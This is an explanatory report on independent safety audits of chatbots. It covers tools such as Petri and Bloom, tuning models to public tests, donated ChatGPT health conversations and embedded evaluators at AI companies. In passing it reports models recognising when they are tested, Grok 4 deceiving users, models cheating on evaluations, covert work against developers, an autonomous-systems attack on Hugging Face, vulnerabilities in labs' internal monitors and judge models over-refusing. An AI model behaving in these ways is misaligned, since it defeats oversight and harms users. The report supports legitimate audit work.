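Both are specialist organisations with their own engineers, so their experience may not apply to a small clinic or charity. UK AISI says that testing advanced models also requires somewhere safe to run untrusted code, a way to track requests to model providers, and computers that can host large models. It found that most teams build this infrastructure from scratch, and in June 2026 it published a guide to its own. A chatbot audit needs less of this than a test of an agent that runs code, but someone still has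 to choose the scenarios, pay for the tokens and judge whether the results make sense.

Singapore's experience also suggests that organisations need people as well as software. Changi Airport has a chatbot called AskMax, which answers questions about check-in, transit, shops and transport. AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025) describes how a government-backed pilot programme paired the airport's operator with PRISM Eval, a testing company in Paris. PRISM Eval attacked the chatbot with its Behaviour Elicitation Tool, which writes hostile prompts and refines them based on the replies. The AI Verify Foundation helped run the programme and had been developing Moonshot since 2023, but the airport still had a specialist partner for the test.

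### Giving regulators a common method

Singapore offers the most direct example of a regulator pointing companies to an open tool. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote a Starter Kit for testing applications built on language models. IMDA planned to add the recommended tests to Moonshot in stages, so developers could run them without writing their own. AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks* lists the four risks the kit covers: hallucination, undesirable content, disclosure of data and vulnerability to hostile prompts.

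The guidelines give companies a common method, but they are voluntary. In Britain and the United States, the documented users are government testing bodies, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which runs its evaluations on Inspect. Their choice of software does not impose any obligation on the companies they test.

A rule that only required companies to "use Petri" would leave most of the important decisions to them. A company could choose the mildest scenarios, a weak auditor model and a lenient judge, and still comply. Singapore's approach is more precise because it recommends particular tests as well as the software that runs them. For an audit built on Petri, a regulator would have to specify at least the version, scenarios, rubric, auditor and judge models, and length of the conversations. It would also have to update that list whenever a provider retired one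 of the models.

### Tuning a chatbot to a public test

If a regulator announces exactly which test it will use, a company could train its model on the published scenarios, or reward the model for replies that score well on the published rubric. A company could also train on the scenarios by accident, because they are posted on the web and training data often comes from there. The chatbot's score would then improve more than its behaviour with real users.

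Weilnhammer and colleagues give this as one reason not to rely on fixed sets of questions, and Abraham and Bucknall share the concern. The risk is plausible, but neither paper measures how often companies do it or how much it raises their scores.

Auditors could measure it with the mix of public and secret prompts suggested earlier for change detection, as long as the two sets are similar. Suppose the old version fails on 10% of the prompts in both sets. If the new version fails on 3% of both, its safety has probably improved generally. If it fails on 3% of the public prompts but 9% of the secret ones, most of the improvement is limited to the published test. Auditors would need about 240 independent conversations for each set to detect a gap between 3% and 9%, according to the formula used earlier for comparing two failure rates.

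Changing a chatbot after a public test can be legitimate. If Petri's scenario about a manic user revealed a real fault and the company taught the model to respond better to mania in general, the test would have served its purpose. The secret scenarios help to distinguish this kind of repair from memorisation of the public scenarios.

Auditors can also make it harder to tune a model to the audit by changing the scenarios regularly. Petri already varies the conversations, because its auditor model improvises from instructions instead of using a fixed list of questions, but a company could still run Petri thousands of times and train on the results. Bloom goes further by writing new scenarios, so an auditor can reuse the same description of a behaviour and test it in situations the company hasn't seen.

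New scenarios make it harder to compare results with the first audit, because they may be easier or harder than the old ones. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* asks users to cite the full configuration from which they generated a test so that others can reproduce it, but a model may not write identical scenarios twice. Auditors should save the scenarios themselves, reuse them for direct comparisons and generate new ones to check for tuning.

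Keeping scenarios private also has drawbacks, because other researchers can't repeat a secret test and a company that fails one can't check whether it was fair. Abraham and Bucknall suggest giving qualified outside testers access to questions that aren't public, though they expect this to reduce tuning, not eliminate it. Auditors could also publish a hash of the secret scenarios at the time of the audit and release the full text once they retire them. Anyone could then confirm that the auditors hadn't rewritten the test after seeing the results.

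Scenarios also become less secret with use, because the company receives every message the auditor sends. When Petri or Bloom runs the test, the company sees the conversation but not the instructions used to generate it. If the auditor uses a fixed list of questions instead, the company sees the whole list during the first audit, so the auditor may need to replace a private list after every audit.

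Publication might also help models recognise a test, since they could learn what a typical Petri conversation looks like. Anthropic tried to make the conversations less recognisable by rewriting scenarios and adding a filter that checks each of the auditor's messages and has implausible ones replaced before the model under test sees them. With both changes, Claude models showed awareness of being tested less often, with a median reduction of 47%. The researchers mainly looked for cases where a model stated in its reasoning that it was being tested, and they had no firm evidence of how much silent recognition had fallen.

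### Tools made by an audited company

Anthropic designed Petri and also sells models that people test with it. Its priorities could influence the results even if it didn't rig the tool, because someone had to decide which behaviours deserved a scenario, what counted as misconduct and how severely to score it. Anthropic acknowledges that the absolute scores depend on how many scenarios could provoke a given behaviour, a number it calls largely arbitrary, and recommends using the scores mainly to compare models.

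Those comparisons can also favour the tool's maker. In the Petri 2.0 results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did best overall, while Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users. Anthropic had tested its own models and OpenAI's with reasoning switched off, hoping to see a wider range of behaviour. It disclosed this, but a tester who chose differently might have found a different ranking.

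One way to reduce the conflict of interest is to have someone else maintain the tool. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic transferred Petri's development to Meridian Labs, an independent nonprofit, in May 2026. Anthropic said the move would help people across the industry see the results as neutral and credible. Anthropic can no longer decide alone which scenarios to add or remove. However, much of what Meridian Labs inherited still reflects Anthropic's early choices, and changing the maintainer doesn't automatically correct them.

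Another safeguard is to use auditor and judge models from several companies. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic ran all 181 scenarios with one of its own models as auditor and again with one from OpenAI. Models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI then each scored all 362 transcripts, producing 1,086 sets of scores for every model tested. Readers could compare these scores to see whether Claude judges were lenient toward Claude. However, the people running an audit have to choose this arrangement. The example commands in Meridian Labs' instructions use Claude models as both auditor and judge, so anyone who copies them will run the audit without this safeguard.

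A panel of judges can't correct for a missing scenario. If nobody at Anthropic had thought to test how a chatbot responds to an eating disorder, three judges from three companies would have nothing to score. Outsiders can fill such gaps, as Weilnhammer and colleagues did for mental health, because the tool accepts new scenarios and dimensions. This is the best reply to the objection, because people with other priorities can replace the parts of the audit that reflect the company's.

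### Permission to run the tests

An auditor may have the software and still lack permission to use it on a commercial chatbot. As noted earlier, six of nine providers have terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way. Cohere's terms prohibit using its service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". The other five have clauses about competing products that might apply to a safety audit. Abraham and Bucknall counted only Meta, DeepSeek and AI21 as permitting benchmarking. The hosting company Together AI also forbids "competitive analysis or benchmarking".

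Some companies are open in one respect and restrictive in another. Cohere earned a larger share of its available points on Abraham and Bucknall's disclosure scorecard than any other provider, even though it has the most explicit ban. Anthropic publicly released a tool for auditing models, but its terms could discourage people from auditing its own models.

In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause about competing products. Abraham and Bucknall cite press reports that benchmarking was among Anthropic's concerns. The case shows that companies enforce these clauses, but OpenAI is a direct competitor, and Anthropic may treat a university or a nonprofit auditor differently. Even so, uncertainty alone may put off a small organisation that can't afford a legal dispute.

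Automatic safeguards can stop an audit even when no one disputes the contract. Meridian Labs warns Petri users that providers may block accounts that send too many harmful requests. *Audit tools of the trade* reports a similar problem with the models chosen to conduct and grade its audits. OpenAI's system flagged some of GPT-5.6 Sol's work as a possible cybersecurity risk and refused to continue, so the researchers had to leave that model out of one of their three analyses. Claude Sonnet 5 refused so often as a judge that they replaced it with three open-weight models. They also decided not to test GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because they expected many refusals.

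Abraham and Bucknall want a safe harbour for good-faith testing, which would legally protect testers who meet set conditions. Testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a set period. The law already offers comparable protection in areas such as copyright and whistleblowing.

The details of the protection would determine who benefits. A strict ban on commercial purposes could exclude paid audit firms such as PRISM Eval, although companies and regulators may depend on them. If testers had to notify the provider before a test, it could prepare the chatbot, but notifying it afterward would still give it a chance to fix the fault. If the rule only prevented lawsuits, the provider could still close the tester's account. Monitoring would require the protection to cover continued access, because an auditor who loses an account in March can't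 run the comparison in June.

### What a later auditor needs

A later auditor needs more than an audit's software, though people often call an audit "open" when only the software is public. The risks of publishing an audit differ for each of its parts.

| Part of the audit | What a later auditor can do with it | Main risk of publishing it |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Run the conversations and scoring in the same way | Companies can rehearse the audit |
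| Scenarios | Put the new version in the same situations | Companies can train on them |
| Rubric | Apply the same standard | Companies can train for high scores |
| Transcripts | Check the original scores and have a new judge rescore them | Harmful instructions or secret scenarios may become public |
| Results | See what the first auditors concluded | Readers may compare scores from different tests |

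Of these, a later auditor most needs the scenarios, the rubric and the transcripts, along with the model names and settings from the audit record. The exact code matters too, as the two LLaMA scores show, but a competent team can often rebuild lost software from a good description. After the test itself, the transcripts are the most important thing for the first auditors to preserve, because nobody can recreate the old chatbot's replies once the provider has withdrawn it.

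Transcripts can also reveal that a score was wrong. CAISI searched its records for cases in which models had cheated on evaluations. It had tested too many models on too many benchmarks for people to read every transcript, so it built a system on Inspect that used language models to review them. UK AISI and Meridian Labs have since built Inspect Scout, an open-source tool for the same kind of work, and NIST says its staff helped shape the design. A later auditor who received only the scores couldn't check for cheating this way.

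Shared databases mostly help people find and interpret results. Batzner and colleagues designed a common format that records who ran a test, which model they tested, how they accessed it, what settings they used and what the score means. It marks unknown settings as missing, so readers won't mistake them for defaults. Contributors can't alter a record once the accompanying database has accepted it, and corrections appear separately. By May 2026, the database held more than 200,000 results. Contributors can include every prompt and reply but don't have to, even though a re-audit would often need them.

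A later auditor doesn't need all of the first audit's materials to be public. The first auditors could publish the code, the results and some example scenarios, then leave the remaining scenarios and the full transcripts with a regulator or university, which could release them to qualified auditors who agreed not to pass them on. This would limit the company's ability to tune its model to the test and would keep dangerous material out of circulation. The regulator or university would need money to store the files and a duty to share them with auditors the company hadn't chosen.

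## What outside tests cannot see and who acts on the findings

Auditors who have the old scenarios, rubric and transcripts can repeat a test, but it covers only the situations someone thought to simulate. Real users have medical histories and months of earlier chats. They ask about some subjects far more often than others, and they may act on the advice after they close the app. The company also keeps changing the system behind the replies. Researchers have begun to fill some of these gaps by collecting real conversations, and a few companies now let outside auditors work inside their offices.

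### Real health conversations from four countries

For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, published in October 2026, two researchers asked ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their entire chat histories. They recruited people through Clickworker, a crowdsourcing site, and paid them in line with the local minimum wage. Participants downloaded their chats with OpenAI's export feature, and a script on their own device removed names, email addresses and similar details before the upload. The 1,252 participants donated 202,590 conversations from between December 2022 and February 2026, and 15,555 of these were about health.

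A Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, judged the replies, so no OpenAI model graded OpenAI's answers. It rated how likely each reply was to harm someone's health, how severe the harm could be and how well the reply guarded against it, then gave an overall safety score from 1 to 7. Each conversation received the score of its worst reply. The researchers classed scores of 3 or below as high-risk.

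At least half of the health conversations in every country scored 6 or 7, but between 21% (Nigeria) and 26% (Pakistan) were high-risk. Risk varied most by subject. Questions about managing an illness were high-risk 40% to 48% of the time, compared with 8% to 12% for general health information. In one conversation, ChatGPT advised against tuberculosis screening for an infant who had been exposed to the disease. In another, it gave a pregnant user specific medication doses without suggesting that she consult anyone.

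The judge is not a doctor. One of the researchers read 128 of the high-risk conversations and found a concrete fault in each, but did not look for dangerous answers the judge had missed. The records also end with the chat, so they can't show whether the infant's parent followed the advice or whether the child became ill.

### Safety by model version

OpenAI's export lists the model used in each conversation, information that outsiders usually can't get from the app. The researchers used it to compare versions, leaving out conversations that involved more than one model.

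| Country | High-risk with GPT-3.5 | With GPT-5.1 | With GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 10.9% | 28.9% | 13.8% |
| Brazil | 6.2% | 34.6% | 29.7% |
| Nigeria | 4.6% | 30.4% | 10.0% |
| Pakistan | 22.2% | 37.1% | 23.7% |

The high-risk rate rose from GPT-3.5 through GPT-4o and GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, although it was nearly the same for GPT-4o and GPT-5. The figures for GPT-5.2 come from only 30 to 282 conversations per country. The smaller GPT-5-mini was high-risk 30% to 41% of the time, compared with 19% to 24% for GPT-5. An audit of GPT-5 alone would have understated how often GPT-5-mini's users received high-risk answers.

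These figures don't prove that the newer models caused the increase. The newer models served later conversations, when people may have been asking riskier questions. They may also refuse less and keep conversations going longer, which gives them more chances to produce one bad reply. The pattern remained when the researchers adjusted for subject and country. It also appeared among 240 people who had asked both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 health questions. Of their conversations, 19.0% were high-risk with GPT-5 and 27.8% with GPT-5.1. Still, the model version explained little of the difference between safe and risky conversations, and the researchers conclude only that risk did not decline as OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT.

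### What users had already told the chatbot

The researchers then rescored some of the replies, taking the user's history into account. GPT-5-mini extracted lasting facts about illnesses, habits, family and state of mind from each person's earlier chats. The judge received this profile along with the conversation and assessed whether the reply was safe for that person.

This was possible for 5,657 conversations from 427 users. The high-risk share rose from 29.3% to 44.9%, and about a quarter of the conversations that had seemed low-risk became high-risk. Fitness advice changed the most, by 26 to 30 percentage points. When a user in India asked about muscle toning, ChatGPT recommended heavy compound exercises. The reply's score fell from 6 to 1 after the judge was told that the user had previously had surgery on the small intestine, which made a hernia a serious danger.

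The new instructions could explain part of the increase, because they had the judge look for vulnerabilities and let it adjust the overall score by a point. But the ratings for likelihood, severity and safeguards used the same scales as before, and all three moved towards greater risk. It is also unclear whether ChatGPT could see the earlier chats when it answered. If it couldn't, the advice was just as dangerous, but the remedy would be for ChatGPT to ask the user about injuries and illnesses first.

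Auditors can add histories like these to simulated tests. For example, a simulated user could mention surgery in one chat and ask for an exercise plan in another. But few auditors would have thought to treat fitness advice as high-risk before seeing the real records.

### Comparing real records with simulated tests

Real conversations show how often people encounter each kind of problem. Suppose a chatbot gives unsafe answers to 40% of questions about symptoms or illnesses and 10% of other health questions. A test with equal numbers of each would produce a failure rate of 25%. In the donated chats, about a third of health conversations concerned symptoms or illnesses, and with that mix the rate would be 20%. Diakopoulos similarly considers donated data better evidence than simulated users for audits of online feeds, because it reflects what people experienced.

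Simulated tests cover rare dangers much better than donated conversations do. A random sample of 1,000 donated conversations would include about 77 on health, and only about four of those would have the lowest safety score. An auditor can instead write 1,000 test conversations about emergencies. The donors had also agreed to share their chats for money, and in India and Pakistan they were mostly young and male. People who had confided in ChatGPT during a crisis may have been less willing to take part.

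Simulated users have no privacy to lose, but real health chats can reveal a great deal about a person even without a name. Checking advice against someone's history means reading more of it. The researchers suggest that any profiles used for safety checks could stay on the user's device, expire or remain under the user's control. Companies already hold far more complete records than any donation project, but their customers haven't necessarily agreed to let auditors read them.

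Donated records provide a late warning. The study appeared eight months after its last conversations, when OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.6 Sol. A permanent panel of donors could be faster. The study's 1,252 participants produced an average of about 400 health conversations a month. By the formula given earlier for comparing two failure rates, detecting a rise from 19% to 28% takes about 340 independent conversations per version. If everyone switched to a new version at once, a panel of this size might detect such a rise in a month or two, allowing for the similarity among each person's chats. The panel would rely on OpenAI's export feature and need no further permission from the company.

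The study supports Maurice Chiodo's case for sampling real use, because its most surprising result came from real histories. But Jacob Steinhardt's objection that random samples can't reveal problems in advance also applies to the study, because real people had already received every dangerous answer in it.

OpenAI has tried to combine the two approaches. AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026) describes a method that replays past conversations, with privacy protections, on a new model before its release. OpenAI reports that this improved its estimates of risk and made models less likely to recognise a test. A replay can't show how users would have responded to the new model's answers, and past conversations can't include uses that nobody has thought of yet. Outsiders have no access to OpenAI's logs, but a panel of users who donate their conversations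 could let independent researchers run a smaller version of the test.

### Letting outsiders into the company

Donated chats and simulated users can't reveal that an engineer has edited a system prompt or that a training run is going wrong. Until recently, even invited testers saw little of this and couldn't publish freely. OpenAI explained in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside testers signed confidentiality agreements and needed its written approval before publishing. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal teams still had to approve the post.

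Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026 that AI companies embed outside evaluators. The next month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Their task is to assess the risks of Anthropic's models and publish the results. Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require them to redact sensitive information.

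METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Because METR was allowed to disclose this and describe the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, readers know that the public case is incomplete, but they can't check the missing part.

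In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised employee-like access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors with narrower assignments.

| Assessor | What it will examine | What it will report |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI could detect it | Two public reports |
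| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful results), and probably its monitoring systems later | Findings, subject to OpenAI's rules on publication |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly advice to OpenAI's researchers, with some lessons published |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | One public report, on released models only |

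Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these terms and concludes that the programme is valuable but falls short of Altman's promise.

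Transluce acknowledges that its access isn't "employee-like". According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI, starting in early December. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on any requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce will disclose which access requests OpenAI refused. It will also give the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board its full findings, including anything it can't publish about models used only inside OpenAI.

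Critics told NPR that assessors had no access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

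The broadest and least specific promise came on 3 December, when six companies that had signed a White House accord in September agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Stan (2026) identifies them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. By the same date, each is to form an internal safety-monitoring team and announce a timetable for technical controls. By the end of January, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

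Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes that the accord is nonbinding. The accord sets no date for the auditors to finish, and its dated commitments don't include publishing the results or fixing the problems the auditors find. A company could hire a firm on 31 December to check a few documents and still meet the deadline. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding.

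### Whether embedded auditors stay independent

Chiodo told Krywko that auditors who have a desk, a badge and Friday drinks with the staff will find it hard to criticise people who are almost their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Both also distrust redactions, which Edwards expects companies to make for political and commercial reasons, whatever the technical justification.

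The company can also influence the assessment by choosing a narrow subject, rejecting a particular assessor or declining to renew the arrangement after a critical report. Payment could add to the pressure, which is presumably why Transluce isn't accepting any for its pilot. OpenAI is, however, covering the computing costs. Anthropic's criteria for independence exclude evaluators who hold shares in the company they assess, and OpenAI's protocols cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

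Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders can't test a model meaningfully without this access. Outside tests usually examine the final version shortly before release. By then, the model may already have caused harm inside the company, and the test can't show whether the company's own monitors work. Apollo's main example is an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The behaviour arose much earlier in development, so Apollo believes that a test of the final version could not have caught it.

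Apollo benefits from demand for embedded evaluators, but other evidence supports its argument. In 2026, outside researchers spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and another three weeks testing OpenAI's. According to METR, whose staff took part both times, they found new vulnerabilities at both companies. Conversations with ChatGPT or Claude would not have revealed them. Chiodo thinks auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents are no more useful to them than none. Apollo agrees that auditors need to talk to staff, but Chiodo worries more about what auditors will give up in return.

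Companies and auditors can reduce the danger by rotating staff, publishing every refusal of access and having a separate outside team repeat the tests that don't require confidential information. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, argued that repeatable tests matter as well as access. An outside team could rerun an embedded audit's prompts but couldn't reproduce a private conversation with an engineer.

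Embedded auditors could see a change to a chatbot on the day it happens, but their current assignments mostly concern more extreme risks. OpenAI's first assessments focus on models during training and internal use. Apollo's team has no stated role in reviewing edits to ChatGPT's system prompt. Transluce's review is the most relevant to the failures of 2025, because it examines the scope of OpenAI's own tests. A similar review in early 2025 might have revealed that a test for sycophancy was missing.

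Embedding doesn't automatically make the work continuous either. METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report in May, and parts of the August 2026 report in October and November.

### Who has to act on a finding

An audit alone doesn't make anyone accountable. Diakopoulos describes it as a source of information that others must understand and use. If auditors discovered that a new version of a chatbot often gives pregnant users medication doses without telling them to consult a doctor, few of the people who could respond would be required to.

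| Who | What they can do | What obliges them to do it |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Fix or withdraw the version and tell users | Mostly its own policies; California's SB 1119 where children use companion chatbots |
| An embedded auditor | Report the fault to the company and publish it, subject to redactions | Its agreement with the company |
| OpenAI's board committee | Question the executives about Transluce's full findings | No deadline in the terms Transluce has published |
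| A business using the model | Stop using it, or stay on an older version while one is available | Its duties to its own customers |
| California prosecutors | Seek penalties under SB 1119 for harm to children | They decide which cases to bring |
| The European Commission | Ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines | It decides when to use these powers |

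The company can act fastest, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o. But the auditors can't order the company to fix or withdraw a model. If it disagrees with them about the danger, they can only publish what their agreement allows and hope that customers or officials respond.

Penalties depend on who was harmed and how. SB 1119 allows prosecutors to act on certain harms to children, but the pregnant user in this example is probably an adult. The audit laws in Illinois and New York City wouldn't cover this fault either, and the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites evidence that the New York law was too narrow to have much effect even on employers' behaviour. General consumer law might help someone who has already been injured, if they can show that the chatbot's advice caused the injury.

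The clearest gap is that none of the audit laws or agreements described so far requires a company to find and warn people who have already received the bad advice. Drugs must be monitored after approval, a practice called pharmacovigilance, and the health researchers point out that chatbots' medical advice has nothing comparable. A company could correct the model overnight while a user continued to take the wrong dose. It could search its own logs for the faulty answers and warn her without letting an auditor read her messages, though that search would raise its own privacy questions.

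Nobody has a clear duty to respond to independent researchers, either. The health study found repeated failures in ChatGPT's advice, but OpenAI doesn't have to answer it, and no health regulator is responsible for deciding whether the evidence is strong enough to act on. OpenAI could reasonably object that a language model did the scoring and that the participants weren't representative. A regulator could settle the matter by asking doctors to review a sample of the conversations.

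Auditors' agreements could specify who must respond to a serious finding and by when. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has asked for time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That delay makes sense for a jailbreak that others could copy, but a pregnant user needs the warning immediately. Someone also has to rerun the test to confirm that the fix worked. Transluce's six weeks will end in January. It and OpenAI intend to begin a fuller assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details.
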